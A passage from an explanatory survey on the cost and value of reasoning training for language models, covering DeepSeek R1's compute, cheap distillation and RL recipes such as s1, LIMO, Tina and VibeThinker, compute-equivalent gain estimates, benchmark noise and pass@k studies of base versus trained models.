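V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Generating a token normally takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes another 4. Epoch AI raised the generation figure to 4 because V3's attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, requires a lot of arithmetic when the text is long. This brings the total to 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token.

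DeepSeek's charts showed about 8,000 training steps and answers averaging about 4,000 tokens. They did not show how many answers the model wrote at each step, so Epoch AI assumed 1,024 questions per step with 64 answers each, as in an earlier DeepSeek paper. This gives 524 million answers and about 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the 3 × 10^24 used to pretrain V3. If the processors worked as efficiently as in pretraining, the cost would be about $1 million. Epoch AI said this batch size was its largest source of uncertainty and thought the result could easily be twice the true figure.

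It was much further off than that. The Nature version gives 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or 5.3 million answers in all. With Epoch AI's other assumptions unchanged, the calculation becomes

5.3 million × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about a hundredth of the original estimate and 0.2% of the compute used for pretraining. The true figure is probably higher, because the run lasted longer than Epoch AI assumed and DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length near the end. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the total would be at least 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5% of pretraining compute.

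Epoch AI thus overestimated the arithmetic by a factor of roughly 40 to 100, but the cost of R1-Zero only by a factor of five, because it also greatly overestimated the processors' efficiency, which partly offset the first error. It assumed that an H800 could perform at most 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second and calculated that V3's pretraining achieved 23% of that speed. At the maximum speed, R1-Zero's 101,000 H800 hours could have supplied about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the run used 1% to 3% of that. Epoch AI had considered an efficiency of 5% but dismissed it as unrealistic.

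Waiting for long answers to finish probably explains much of this. DeepSeek's model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 training steps, and the whole run had 650 of these rounds, each lasting about 18 minutes. DeepSeek was serving R1 to customers at 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer at the original limit of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, and one at the later limit takes 22. DeepSeek used a method that drafts several tokens ahead to finish the longest answers sooner, but many processors must still have been mostly idle while the last answers finished.

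R1's reasoning training therefore cost about 5% as much as pretraining and probably took nearer 1% as much arithmetic. The cost depends partly on software, so a developer who keeps the processors busier could do the same training for less.

### Distillation and very small training sets

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had made for R1. It went through the set two or three times, or 9 to 13 billion tokens in total. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 18 trillion tokens Alibaba used to pretrain the Qwen2.5 models. DeepSeek did not report a cost, but fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter version works out to roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost a few thousand dollars at $2 per GPU-hour and ordinary efficiency.

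The Qwen versions scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 at 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion, 69.7% at 14 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion. The Llama versions scored 50.4% at 8 billion and 70.0% at 70 billion. These figures do not isolate the effect of size, because the starting models also differed in their earlier training. Guo and colleagues list the two smallest Qwen models as already having extra training in mathematics, and the largest Llama model as already having instruction training.

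The s1 experiment used 1,000 examples instead of 800,000. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors, or about seven processor-hours, and cost less than $20. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) started with a pool of 59,000 problems, removed those that two Qwen models could already solve, and then chose from across subjects, favoring problems that needed long solutions. Training on the selected set gave 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 36.7% for a random 1,000 from the same pool. Training on all 59,000 took 394 processor-hours and gave 53.3%, one more problem out of 30 than the selected set.

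The s1 paper also describes budget forcing, a method for controlling how long the model reasons. To stop the model early, the program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. To make it continue, the program replaces that marker with the word "Wait" when the model writes it, after which the model often rechecks its work. This raised s1's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7% without further training. The increase amounts to two more problems solved, so it is weak evidence for the method.

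In *LIMO*, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same starting model used in *s1*, on 817 worked solutions and reported that its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. They argue that a model with enough mathematics in its pretraining needs only a few very good demonstrations. Their result supports this, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the *s1* test gave the same model 26.7% before fine-tuning, about ten points higher than the *LIMO* test did.

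### When more data helps

Guha and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build an SFT set, and their results kept improving as the set grew. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1.2 million examples. It scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. They also found that QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, was a better teacher than R1, although R1 scored higher on tests.

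These findings are compatible. A thousand examples seem to be enough to make a 32-billion-parameter model write long solutions and use much of the mathematics it already has, but the model can still improve. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on about 800 times as many examples, scored 72.6%, well above both s1 and LIMO. The teachers and the exact starting models differed, so the number of examples may not explain the whole gap.

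### Small models and low prices

The $9 run produced one of the models in *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Southern California. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, training only a small LoRA addition to its weights. They used two mid-range Nvidia processors that rent for about $1 an hour each. The best version trained on a set of 7,000 problems, with four attempts at each, and performed best about halfway through the set. It scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, up from 23.3% for the starting model. Its average over six tests of mathematics and science rose from 41.2% to 50.6%.

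Wang and colleagues suggest that LoRA works here because the model mostly learns the form of a good solution and keeps its existing knowledge. This fits their training logs, where test accuracy peaked at about the point where the format reward and answer length became unstable. But the starting model had already learned to reason from R1's outputs, so Tina shows how cheaply a developer can refine a reasoning model and provides little evidence about the cost of making one.

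*Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B, which the Chinese company Sina Weibo trained from a Qwen mathematics model for $7,800. The base model had scored 6.7% on AIME 2024, and VibeThinker-1.5B scored 80.3%, slightly more than R1. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, made from the same Qwen model, scored 28.9%.

Its method aims for variety before accuracy. During SFT, the developers regularly saved the model and measured its pass@k. They picked the best version for each branch of mathematics and averaged these versions' weights. Reinforcement learning then emphasized problems that the model solved about half the time. This works against GRPO's tendency, described earlier, to give large advantages to rare successes.

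In June 2026 the company applied a longer version of this recipe to Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeThinker-3B* that the resulting model scored 94.3% on AIME 2026 and 80.2% on LiveCodeBench, level with DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. They also tested it on 32 problems from eight LeetCode programming contests held in April and May 2026. The model made four attempts at each problem, and 123 of the 128 attempts passed all the tests. Because the contests were so recent, contamination is unlikely to explain this result.

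AIME is now so easy for the best models that their scores on it hardly differ. The gap between VibeThinker-3B and larger models is wider on harder tests. On OJBench, a set of difficult programming problems, VibeThinker-3B scored 38.6% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 58.8%. On GPQA Diamond, VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2%, while several large models in the comparison scored above 80%.

Xu and colleagues explain the GPQA result by proposing that reasoning needs few parameters but broad knowledge needs many. Their own table casts some doubt on this, because Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger, scored 76.2% on GPQA Diamond while doing worse in mathematics. Part of the gap may therefore come from what Sina Weibo chose to train rather than from the model's size.

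They also report a higher AIME score, 97.1%, achieved with more computing per question. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, picks five important claims from each solution and tries to refute them. Each solution's vote is weighted by the fraction of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so refuting one of the five cuts the vote to about a third. Like s1's budget forcing, this method changes how the model is used without further training.

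The table gives the main reported figures. Scores are percentages on AIME 2024 unless the table says otherwise.

| Model | Starting model | Stated training cost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3 base | $294,000 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | – | – | 72.6 |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 7 processor-hours | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | 16.5 | 57.1 |
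| Tina (best version) | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | $9 | 23.3 | 43.3 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | $7,800 | 6.7 | 80.3 |
| VibeThinker-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | – | – | 94.3 (AIME 2026) |

### What the prices leave out

The largest cost missing from these reports is usually that of the teacher model. Tina's $9 excludes the cost of the model it started from, which was distilled from R1. R1 itself cost $294,000 to train from V3, on which DeepSeek had already spent millions. Google paid for the model that wrote s1's solutions. For VibeThinker-3B, Sina Weibo had unnamed "strong teacher models" write several solutions to each problem and sometimes vote on the right answer.

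Selecting the data also takes computation and work. The s1 researchers ran two models on their pool of problems to identify and discard the easy ones. Ye and colleagues selected their 817 examples from a pool of tens of millions of problems. For the second stage of VibeThinker-3B's SFT, Sina Weibo had its earlier model attempt each problem eight times and kept only those it got wrong at least six times.

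Discarded runs add to the cost. Wang and colleagues are unusually open about this. Their $9 covers training and testing one checkpoint, the model as saved at one point in a run. Training and testing all the checkpoints of that run cost $31, and all their experiments together cost $526, 58 times as much as the one checkpoint. DeepSeek's $294,000 leaves out preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model and failed attempts with smaller ones. Sina Weibo learned from a spoiled run that starting VibeThinker-3B's reinforcement learning with a short limit on answers damaged the model in a way that later training did not fully repair, although the same approach had helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

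None of these prices includes salaries. A single engineer's pay for a year would exceed the stated cost of every small run here.

Some reasoning training also takes place during pretraining, which the developer's figures for the reasoning step leave out. Guo and colleagues state that V3's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model had already seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". They think this is why the base model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure of this, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggest that the method does not need such examples.

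An estimate of what it cost to create R1's abilities has to include the omitted costs of V3, the failed runs and the staff. Most of these can be left out when estimating what a newcomer must spend today, because DeepSeek has published the weights and the method. The newcomer still has to pay for staff, some failed runs, and the longer answers that a reasoning model writes every time someone uses it. The newcomer's cost is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, and the low prices are a fair guide to it.

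### How many of the gains survive a second test

The scores, like the prices, need careful reading. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) retested many of the small reasoning models under uniform conditions. Scores on small mathematics tests varied by roughly 5 to 15 points depending on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, including which tokens the model picks. The wording of the prompt and the sampling settings also changed the results, and running the same model on different hardware could change its AIME score by several points.

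The main reason is that AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 40% chance on every problem and attempts each once, its score has a standard deviation of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) ≈ 0.09

or 9 points. The real figure is somewhat lower because some problems are nearly certain successes or failures. Averaging 64 attempts at each problem, as DeepSeek and Sina Weibo do, reduces it to about 1 point.

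Tina's results show how much scores from single attempts can vary. Wang and colleagues repeated one of their runs with LoRA additions of different ranks. The AIME 2024 score was 30.0% at rank 8, 46.7% at rank 32 and 20.0% at rank 64. Most of this variation was probably chance, because the average over all six tests stayed between 47% and 49%. They also compared training sets of 1,400 to 94,000 problems and concluded that quality matters more than size, but the averages for these sets differed by less than three points, which is too little to support that conclusion.

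Tina's reported scores also include some luck, because Wang and colleagues tested many checkpoints and reported the best one from each run. The gain depends just as much on the starting score. They measured 23.3% for DeepSeek's distilled model, while DeepSeek had reported 28.9% from 64 attempts per problem. Using DeepSeek's figure as the starting score reduces Tina's gain on AIME from 20 points to 14.

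Hochlehnert and colleagues found that weak baselines of this kind were common. In their retest, most projects that had applied more reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no statistically reliable gain. DeepScaleR, which had trained for much longer than most, was an exception. Reinforcement learning did improve Qwen's base models, but often not beyond the instruction-tuned versions that Alibaba had already released. Several of the models also did noticeably worse on AIME 2025 than their AIME 2024 scores suggested. SFT on a stronger model's solutions held up much better, with large gains that carried over to other tests.

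This criticism applies to small differences between models already trained to reason, not to the large gains. A rise from 15.6% to 77.9%, with 64 attempts at each problem, is far larger than chance could produce. VibeThinker-1.5B's gains are also too large to be chance, although its starting scores probably understate what its base model could do. The base model's 0.0% on LiveCodeBench, for example, may only mean that its programs were in the wrong format.

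### Cases without controls

In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Raschka points out that Sina Weibo did not test the training with each stage removed, so a before-and-after score can't show how much of the result came from the synthetic data, the reinforcement learning or the later self-distillation. He also notes that the company took other models' scores from their developers' reports instead of running all the models under the same conditions.

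Comparing one report with another does not show which change produced a gain. DeepSeek and Sina Weibo started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, but Sina Weibo's version scored 51 points higher on AIME 2024. Sina Weibo worked months later, probably used better teacher models, and added reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek had left out. Any of these differences could account for most of the gap.

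Published reports also overrepresent successes, because a team whose model does not improve has little reason to write one. Readers therefore cannot tell from these reports how often a cheap recipe fails, or on which base models.

No developer has reported how much a model would have improved if the computing used for reasoning training had gone into more pretraining instead. V3's pretraining took about 180,000 processor-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, R1's 147,000 hours would have covered another 0.8 trillion tokens, or 5.5% more than the 14.8 trillion V3 was trained on. That much extra text is very unlikely to have raised the base model's AIME score by 60 points, but DeepSeek did not train such a model, so its report does not show how much more pretraining would have been needed.

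## How much extra pretraining the step is worth

Researchers have used existing models to estimate how much extra pretraining would match the effect of reasoning training. They express the answer as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) uses a graph of capability against training compute to explain the gain from a better training method. A better method shifts the curve to the left, because the developer needs less compute to reach any given level of capability, and the size of the shift is the gain. A single number describes the gain fully only if the whole curve shifts by the same factor. If the method helps large models more than small ones, or mathematics more than writing, the number depends on the model size or task used to measure it.

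### The measure before reasoning models

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) applied the measure to a range of improvements that need little compute, a year before o1. They start with a model that has training compute C and test score p, and an improvement that raises the score to p*. They then estimate C′, the training compute that would produce p* without the improvement. The gain is C′ / C. The extra compute has to go into ordinary pretraining, not into training on text chosen to suit the test.

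"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" estimates how much more pretraining compute would improve a model as much as a step such as fine-tuning does. It reports no new experiments and takes its scores from other papers, so it can often give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the fine-tuning was worth more than a 20-fold increase in pretraining compute. It took about 0.1% as much compute as the pretraining.

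Several of the improvements they studied later became ingredients of reasoning models, or close relatives of them.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | more than 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | more than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
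| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on selected scientific text, plus majority voting | more than 2,000 on two mathematics tests, more than 6 on two science tests | 10% | more than 64 times in mathematics, 16 in science |

Davidson and colleagues estimated how many times the training compute it would take to raise a test score as much as each improvement did. Most of the gains they could estimate were above 5, though they place little confidence in any single figure. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Improvements with larger gains tended to cost more, either in fine-tuning or each time someone used the model. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test does not make an improvement as useful as five times the training compute, because more pretraining helps with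 nearly everything and most of these improvements help with one kind of task.

### From GPT-4o to o1

In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the gain from reasoning training in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They collected the training compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models and fitted an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to them. They found the amount of pretraining compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, then divided that amount by the compute used to train GPT-4o, which they consider o1's likely starting point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 9.

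Ho and Berg think the reasoning models they studied took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. Matching o1 on GPQA Diamond through pretraining alone would have taken another eight times GPT-4o's training compute, while the reasoning step probably took less than a fifth of GPT-4o's training compute. If so, a unit of compute spent on reasoning training was worth at least 40 units of further pretraining on this test. This ignores the extra compute o1 uses to produce longer answers.

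The estimate is sensitive to the slope of the curve. A simple sigmoid has the form

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b log₁₀ C))

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. If the starting model lies on the curve, the gain works out to

gain = 10^((logit p* − logit p) / b), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

In an invented example, a model scores 50% before reasoning training and 75% after. The difference in logits is 1.10, and with a slope of b = 1.15 the gain is 9. Halving the slope squares the gain, in this case to 81, and Ho and Berg estimated the slope from only a handful of models.

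Newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve probably rises more steeply than it would from compute alone. For this reason, Ho and Berg think they may have underestimated the gain. The estimate could also be too high. They divide by the compute that GPT-4o actually used, so if GPT-4o was already better than the curve predicts for that compute, the estimated gain from reasoning training includes that advantage.

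They repeated the calculation with o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, and with two mathematics tests: MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in a set from high-school competitions) and OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for AIME). The gains were again on the order of 10. The pairing of GPT-4o with o3 is the least certain, because OpenAI may have built o3 on a later model, GPT-4.1.

The estimate for Anthropic's models comes from comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This assumes that the second is the first with reasoning training added, which fits Anthropic's description of it as an upgrade but which Anthropic has not confirmed. The gain, as a multiple of pretraining compute, ranged from 1 to 100 depending on the test and the length of reasoning allowed, with a central estimate of about 10. The gain was larger on Mock AIME than on MATH in the GPT family, and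 the reverse was true in the Claude family. These results are good evidence that the step was worth several times the pretraining compute on some tests, but the range is too wide to establish that the factor is 9 rather than 5 or 30.

Although DeepSeek published a lot about R1, Ho and Berg found too few DeepSeek models to fit a curve. DeepSeek had also partly trained V3 on the output of an earlier R1 built on its previous model, V2.5, so V3 already has some of the benefit of reasoning training. Comparing V3 with R1 therefore understates the gain.

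### Better training or longer answers

Reasoning models also write much longer answers, and the gain does not account for inference compute, the compute used to answer a question. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that most of the improvement comes from inference compute. He used Epoch AI's data on the same two Claude models.

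Ord plotted the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet against the number of tokens it wrote, at several settings. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, the MATH Level 5 scores lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in length adds about the same number of percentage points. He then extended the line back to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The older model scored 6 percentage points below the line, and Ord attributes this gap to training because it is the gain at equal answer length. The other 28 points of the 34-point improvement came from answers up to 30 times as long. He repeated the analysis for two other tests.

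| Test | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line cannot hold indefinitely. A sigmoid would fit better on Mock AIME, where the older model scored near the bottom of the scale. Ord tried sigmoids and still found that longer answers contributed substantially more than training.

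Ho and Berg had also split the gain between training and longer reasoning, and found that each contributed about half. They measured the effect of training by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking turned off, and the effect of longer reasoning by then turning it on. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and Berg mention this as a source of uncertainty, and Ord corrects for it.

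The correction explains much of the disagreement. On Ord's line for MATH Level 5, a 30-fold increase adds 28 points, or about 19 points per tenfold increase, so answers two to three times as long would add 6 to 9 points. Ho and Berg's method counts those points as training, which would raise training's share of the 34 points from Ord's 18% to between 35% and 44%, or 12 to 15 points. The two analyses also use different units. Ord divides percentage points, while Ho and Berg divide a factor of compute, so an even split of a tenfold gain means two factors of about 3.2.

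Ord's figures are the better measure of how much the model improves at a fixed answer length, but they do not show that 82% of the improvement was available without the training. Taking a majority vote over 64 attempts at each AIME problem, as described earlier, raised GPT-4o's score by only about 4 points. Voting is a cruder use of compute than one long chain of thought, but an ordinary model has little ability to write a useful chain of that length. Ord agrees that models learn to use one productively through reinforcement learning. Since the longer answers depend on the training, any division of the gain between training and answer length is partly arbitrary.

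Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection. Larger tasks also take a person more work, so a model that writes more while completing them has not necessarily become less efficient. The post reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. The objection matters most when researchers compare generations of models on ever longer tasks. It applies less to the split above, because both Claude models answered the same questions.

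### Paying for the gain at each use

In a later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord puts the cost of training the first reasoning models at about 1.01 times that of their base models, and the cost of using them at 30 times when the best results need answers 30 times as long. He also cites two earlier estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute is worth about as much as a 100-fold increase in training compute. At that rate, answers 30 times as long would be worth nearly 10 times the training compute (30^(2/3)). This is close to Ho and Berg's central estimate for the Claude pair, which fits Ord's view that longer answers explain most of the gain. But one of the two earlier estimates comes from programs that play board games, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

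Whether reasoning training takes less compute overall than more pretraining therefore depends on how much people use the model. Suppose that training the original model takes 1 unit of compute and serving it to users takes u units over its lifetime. Reasoning training adds 0.01 units and makes answers 30 times as long, so the total is 1.01 + 30u. The alternative is to use ten times as much compute for pretraining. Developers usually increase the size of the model and the amount of text together, so the model would be about 3.2 times as large and each token would take 3.2 times as much compute. The total is then 10 + 3.2u. The two totals are equal when u is about a third. Above that, the larger model would reach the same score with less compute, if enough text existed to train it.

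According to Ord, the leading developers already spend more on serving their models than on training them. The calculation exaggerates the burden on them, because customers do not need the longest reasoning for every request. But for a person who downloads a model and asks it a few thousand questions, u is close to zero, and someone else has paid for the pretraining. As Davidson and colleagues pointed out in 2023, someone who mainly wants to show that a model can do something should look at the one-time cost, because a single use costs very little.

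The cost of each use has also been falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that the gains come largely with longer chains of thought but disputes that the expense will last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only by a factor of about 3 in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about 5 in a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

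As Epoch AI notes, some of that fall may come from small distilled models that do better on benchmarks than in real work. Cheaper answers would not change Ord's split, which concerns where the gain came from in 2025, but they do make the split less important to anyone who can wait a year.

### Where the gain is close to zero

Ho and Berg also compared the average scores of reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts on the tests in Epoch AI's collection. About a tenth of the tests showed essentially no improvement, which means a compute-equivalent gain of about 1. On most of the others, scores rose by more than 5 percentage points. The gain is below 1 if the training makes a model worse, as happened with R1 on the Chinese set of factual questions.

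Two of the tests with little improvement are GeoBench, which asks a model to work out where a photograph was taken, and Lech Mazur's Writing benchmark, which scores creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly also found o1-preview barely better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing. Ho and Berg think reinforcement learning probably tends to help less with tasks like fiction because programs can't check the results as they can in mathematics, so training gets less feedback. But they found exceptions. Reasoning models did better on VPCT, a test that includes images. On AidanBench, which asks for original answers to open questions, o1 and two smaller or later reasoning models outscored GPT-4.5, a conventional OpenAI model that probably took more compute to train and had a reputation for good writing.

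Reasoning training probably adds little on more than a tenth of tasks in general work, and the share could be much higher for office tasks. Test designers prefer questions with short answers that a program can mark, and reasoning training works best on such questions. Epoch AI's collection of tests is therefore not enough to determine the share.

### Newer models and the next unit of compute

As of September 2026, *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its publications on the subject, included no later estimate of the compute-equivalent gain for reasoning models. Such estimates have become harder to make because developers now put reasoning examples into pretraining, leaving few pairs of models that differ only in reasoning training. Fitting a sigmoid also doesn't produce a useful estimate when a model scores close to 100%.

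The nearest substitute for a direct estimate is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares rates of progress. The paper fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. Three of the measures were a general index of test scores, an index for mathematics, and the length of task that models can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. On these three, the best fit overall was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although there were few early results to compare.

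The step seems to have brought faster progress as well as a one-time jump, but the faster progress has several possible causes. Developers increased reinforcement learning, answer length and the use of reasoning tokens within the same few months, and the analysis cannot separate their effects. The three measures on which progress accelerated also consist largely of programming and mathematics.

These estimates best support the second meaning of "worth more", that reasoning training improves certain test results more than a large increase in pretraining would. For the first reasoning models, equating the step to around 10 times as much pretraining is reasonable on mathematics and science questions, provided that the models can write long answers. The estimates also show a high return per unit of training compute, though only as an average over the whole step. They don't measure value to users.

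A developer choosing between more pretraining and more fine-tuning needs to know the marginal return on each, which requires training the same models with different amounts of both. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes part of such an experiment, using puzzles solved by a sequence of moves. The researchers trained models of ten sizes with pretraining budgets from 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, then fine-tuned them on the same number of puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining still did better after fine-tuning. The benefits of worked reasoning also varied with scale. In the larger models, fine-tuning on answers alone added less and less to pass@16, while fine-tuning on reasoning followed by the answer gave higher scores, especially on harder puzzles. These models are tiny by commercial standards, but the pattern is a reason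 not to apply a factor measured on GPT-4o to a much smaller or larger model.

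## Repeated sampling: does the base model already solve the problems?

A compute-equivalent gain measures how much reasoning training improves a model, but not where the improvement comes from. Researchers can investigate the source by giving the base model many attempts at each problem and checking whether it ever solves the ones the trained model solves reliably.

### Estimating pass@k

The formula given earlier, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, needs a problem's true success rate, p. Researchers only have an estimate of p from a limited number of attempts, and putting that estimate into the formula gives results that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, proposed the estimator that most researchers now use. They draw n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, count the correct ones, c, and compute

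pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of 256 answers are correct, this puts pass@64 at 43.8%, while the simple formula gives 39.5%. The score on a test is the average over its problems.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimator assumes that attempts are independent and that the number of attempts sampled, n, is reasonably large compared with k. When n equals k, the estimate for a single problem is 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 1,024 has a 63% chance of counting as solved after 1,024 attempts, so two runs of the same model can produce different lists of solved problems.

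### How a weaker model can overtake a stronger one

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems, and a trained version always solves six of them and never the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

The trained model is six times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it when each gets nine attempts. With one attempt, the score depends mostly on problems the model solves often, but with many attempts it depends on those the model hardly ever solves.

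A flat curve does not prove that the model can't solve the remaining problems. In an example from *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), one model solves three problems with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90% per attempt, and another solves them with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 25%. The second model overtakes the first at 11 attempts. The first model's score then stays near two thirds for dozens of attempts, although it would eventually solve the 0.1% problem too.

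### The base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. DeepSeek had seen hints of the same pattern while developing GRPO, but only on one instruction-tuned model and two tests. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. They used six mathematics tests, with up to 128 attempts per problem on most and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC23, another set of contest problems. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics with images, but there the starting models had already gone through instruction training or distillation.

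The trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models generally overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, two models with especially strong training began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but still ended up behind them.

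The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, one of which the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level math benchmark. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, which is easier.

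| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps gave most of the benefit and barely reduced coverage, the share of problems that the model solves at least once. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4 points. By then the model had seen each training problem about 29 times, and its pass@1 on those problems had risen to 42.5%, so it was probably overfitting. Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because pass@256 on the training problems also fell, from 67.2% to 64.3%.

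These results are less uniform than the paper's summary, according to which base models overtake trained ones on every test. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, though by at most slightly more than a point. There is strong evidence that RLVR raises pass@1 far more than it raises coverage. The evidence that it always reduces coverage is weaker, and the loss may depend on how long training lasts.

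Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model. Perplexity is low when a model gives a text's tokens high probabilities on average. The solutions had low perplexity, which they take as evidence that the base model could have written them. But they used only two AIME problems, and a low average can hide a decisive step that the base model would rarely produce. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 1 in 10,000, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

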